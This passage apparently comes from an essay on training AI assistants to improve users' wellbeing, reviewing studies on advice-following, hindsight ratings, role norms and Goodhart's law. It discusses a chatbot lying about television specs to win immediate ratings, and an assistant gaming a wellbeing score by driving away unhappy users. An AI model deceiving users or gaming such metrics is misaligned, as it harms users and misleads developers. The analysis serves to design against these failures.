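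Advertisers face a similar delay, because a customer may buy something weeks after seeing an advertisement. *DMRL* (2026) describes methods that use early signals to predict the later result. Anderson and colleagues suggest doing the same for wellbeing. The easiest signals to collect are features of a single reply that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as whether it helps the user see another person's side. *Positive Alignment* suggests watching for early changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others, or checking whether the assistant helps them finish a task while teaching them to do it alone next time. Researchers would still have to show that these signals predict how people's lives go.

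A more expensive option is a second model that reads part of a conversation and forecasts the eventual outcome. Each reply then earns the change in the forecast. Suppose the outcome is a person's rating of their decision a month later, from 0 to 10. The forecast starts at 5, rises to 6 after the first reply and falls to 4 after the second, and the person finally gives a rating of 7. The credits are

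(6 − 5) + (4 − 6) + (7 − 4) = 7 − 5 = 2

The intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the total depends only on the real rating and the first forecast, which the assistant couldn't affect. Adding these credits therefore gives the assistant feedback along the way without changing which conversation scores best. But if developers skip the survey and use the last forecast as the result, the assistant learns to get high forecasts, whether or not people would later give high ratings. Developers also can't use a forecast to determine whether a rating after a month was the right thing to predict.

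The most expensive method is to wait, and then compare whole conversations by how they turned out.

### Advice that people followed

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a randomly assigned control group chatted about hobbies. The follow-up came only two to three weeks later, and about 95% took part.

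Of the people who had discussed a personal matter with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. The control group had discussed hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed the chatbot's tips. People followed advice with serious consequences about as readily as trivial advice.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter scored slightly lower (by 0.09) than the control group. By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero, and both groups were roughly back where they had started. Giving GPT-4o personal information about users made them slightly more likely to follow its advice (77.7%, compared with 73.6% without that information). At the follow-up, these users also reported slightly higher wellbeing than those who got advice that didn't draw on personal information,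 but no higher than the control group.

Each participant had a single conversation with a model from 2024 and self-reported whether they had followed its advice. The study had no control group that went without a conversation. People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies, and people who act on advice may have been ready to change anyway.

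The trial supports Anderson and colleagues' view that people's willingness to take advice is poor evidence that the advice helps them. It also poses a problem for their remedy. Somebody who takes good advice to see a doctor, or to turn down a job, may feel no different three weeks later. If useful advice doesn't change a person's wellbeing score, an assistant can't learn from the score to give that advice. Anderson and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending measures specific to each decision alongside general ones such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

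Ratings may be no better a guide to wellbeing. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, analysed three weeks of conversations between 52 people and the companion chatbot Replika, and found no correlation between how much users liked the interactions and their wellbeing. With 52 people, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest link. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people through five days of conversations about relationships. How useful people found the chatbot and how close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them, so a rating from the first day would have missed much of the change.

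### Rating an answer after the outcome

When people rate advice immediately, they have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this influence by showing raters an outcome before they rated the advice.

In the main test, a customer asks a chatbot which of three products to buy. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the specifications. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something unsuitable scores −1. Buying something suitable scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8.

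Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing and scores 0. If it says the cheapest one has 8K, a customer who is 90% sure this is true buys it expecting a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but gets −1. Customers would therefore rate the lie higher than the truth if asked before delivery, but lower if asked afterwards.

Waiting for real deliveries would be slow, so a language model simulated the customers, their purchases and their later ratings of the chatbot. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer, even if the simulator is wrong about televisions.

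Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 real people, who shopped with requirements the researchers gave them.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

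Before the outcome, customers could hardly tell the two chatbots apart. This clearly shows that immediate ratings can hide a bad result. The models were small and are now old, but the incentive to please the rater doesn't depend on a model's size.

Whether a television has 8K resolution is a plain fact that a simulation can include. To use the method at 1 a.m., developers would have to simulate the person's next morning, which requires a theory of how lost sleep affects that person. An assistant trained on simulations by the experts who misjudged the Chennai trial would have no reason to deceive anyone, but it would learn their mistake. Hindsight also doesn't help much with the cleaner, because she will still give a high rating if the assistant has talked her into loving extra shifts.

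### Whose answers to collect

Simulated people stand in better for some of us than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, assume that a language model predicts most people's preferences and that developers can afford to ask humans about only some of them. Asking wherever it improves average accuracy most could leave a few people badly represented. Their method therefore values each question at roughly

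expected gain in accuracy × priority × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Priority is a weight that developers can raise for a group that matters especially to the application. Current accuracy measures how well the data already represent a person, with 1 as perfect. When ρ is 1, only the expected gain and the priority count. Lower values of ρ favour people whom the data represent badly. At −5, the value used in the main tests, an equal gain counts about 2.5 times as much for a person whose current accuracy is 0.7 as for one at 0.9. A model that has mostly learned from people who sleep at night may predict a night nurse's wishes badly, so she would be among the first people to ask.

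With this setting, getting true answers for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on simulated answers alone and training on true answers alone. The "true" answers in these training experiments were also synthetic, from invented characters, so the figures may not hold for real users. Ding and colleagues call their objective "social welfare", but it measures how accurately the data record people's preferences. An accurate record of what the nurse wants may still be a poor guide to what is good for her. The same rule could still help decide whom to follow up with a month later.

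### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* instead proposes that AI systems follow norms that suit their roles and that the people they affect could agree on. Under this proposal, a good general assistant doesn't assume that what someone prefers in one setting holds in another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person understand them without pretending to know which is best. It considers values that may matter more to the person than their latest request, as well as other people's interests.

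*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) likewise argues that what counts as cooperation often depends on the relationship. Suppose three tired people each tell an AI system that they are fine to carry on.

| The system | What it should say | Who has a say in the norm |
|---|---|---|
| A coach the user chose in order to sleep more | "You wanted to stop at midnight. What's changed?" If the reason is thin, it can argue a little. If the user drops the plan, so does the coach. | The user |
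| A coding tool | Nothing about sleep, unless it affects the work: "This deletes the live database. Do you want to leave it until morning?" | The user, and people who rely on the software |
| A night nurse's scheduling assistant | "That shift leaves you less than the agreed rest. I can't book it, but here are two that fit, and the ward manager can make an exception." | Nurses, patients and managers |

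Of these assistants, only the scheduling assistant should refuse the request, mainly because of the risk to patients. As with the tired lorry driver, the nurse may be right that the extra shift would be good for her. The assistant should still say nothing about how she spends her day off. The coach can be more insistent than the coding tool because its user asked for that.

The three systems can say different things to the same tired person without anyone having to decide whether sleep matters more than work in general. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, people are unlikely ever to agree on a single scale for ranking all outcomes, but will probably find it easier to agree on norms. When a choice has little effect on others, people don't need to agree on norms either, since one person can have a strict coach and their neighbour can have none.

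Nurses on the same ward do have to share a rule. If they can't agree on one, the paper suggests using norms that people would hypothetically agree to. People could abuse this. Taylor could have said that any sensible inspector would accept a shorter day at the same pay, but his own inspectors voted against it. Actual agreements can also be unfair, for example if nurses accept short rests because they can't live on their basic pay. The paper therefore argues that agreements should start from a fair bargaining position, or rest on reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. Even then, the nurses would need evidence about sleep to decide the minimum hours of rest.

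### When wellbeing becomes the score

Developers who trained on a wellbeing score would run into Goodhart's law, roughly the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), if a score omits something that matters, a system may sacrifice a great deal of it for a tiny gain in the score. In the standard example, an AI system playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race.

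An assistant could raise a wellbeing score without helping anyone. Suppose 60 of its users rate their lives at 8 and 40 rate theirs at 4, for an average of 6.4. If its replies put off half of the unhappy users and they ignore the survey, the average rises to 7. Taylor's employers made much the same mistake when they looked only at the labourers who had stayed. An assistant could also raise the score by persuading people to expect less from life. If developers measured regret instead, it could steer people away from difficult things they might regret.

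Anderson and colleagues would first use follow-ups to test assistants, and use them for training only after researchers had validated them. They would also give the assistant several separate targets, including truthfulness and users' agency, with explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. This should help against the cruder tricks. Developers could also count the people who don't reply, and keep some measures out of training to check whether those improve too.

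More measures don't remove the need for a theory of wellbeing. As in the survey about jobs, even the choice between asking about happiness and asking about life satisfaction favours one theory. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) shows how much a formula can settle in advance. It defines wellbeing in terms of time with family (F) and time for rest (R), relative to baseline amounts F₀ and R₀. In the standard form of such a formula,

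W = (F/F₀)^μ × (R/R₀)^ν

where μ and ν are positive numbers that researchers estimate from surveys. If ν were 0.3, 10% more rest would raise anyone's wellbeing by about 3%. The workers in Chennai would count as better off for their extra rest whatever the trial had found, and so would a retired man who already has more empty afternoons than he can fill.

Anderson and colleagues say that their proposal doesn't commit anyone to a single philosophy. *Positive Alignment* also aims to draw on all the main theories, and warns that training for a single stand-in for wellbeing, such as happiness or productivity, could distort people's lives. But someone still has to decide how much each thing counts, as with the munitions worker's Sunday. If the user decides, the score again depends partly on preferences.

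### Who would switch it on

An opt-in mode may miss the people who most need it. Van Dongen's volunteers, who barely noticed how their short nights were affecting them, might have seen no reason to ask for a coach. Someone who enjoys being told that their ex was entirely to blame has little reason to switch to an assistant that might disagree. If the people who sign up are already keen to change, their follow-up answers will be a poor guide to everyone else.

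Anderson and colleagues mostly defend keeping the mode opt-in. Making it the default would risk giving people an intrusive, moralising assistant they never asked for. They want the mode to be widely accessible, and they want companies to publish what each mode is optimised for. Asking users to opt in also addresses some of the privacy concerns, since a company should get permission before asking, for example, how someone's marriage is going a month after giving them advice. Anderson and colleagues still want to collect as little information as possible.

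A company could go slightly further without overriding anyone by asking every user once which role they want the assistant to play, and making it easy to change later. This would reach people who never open the settings. Asking wouldn't be neutral, as Anderson and colleagues accept, because defaults and labels influence what people pick. A button marked "coach" will probably attract different users from one marked "wellbeing support", even if both lead to the same model.
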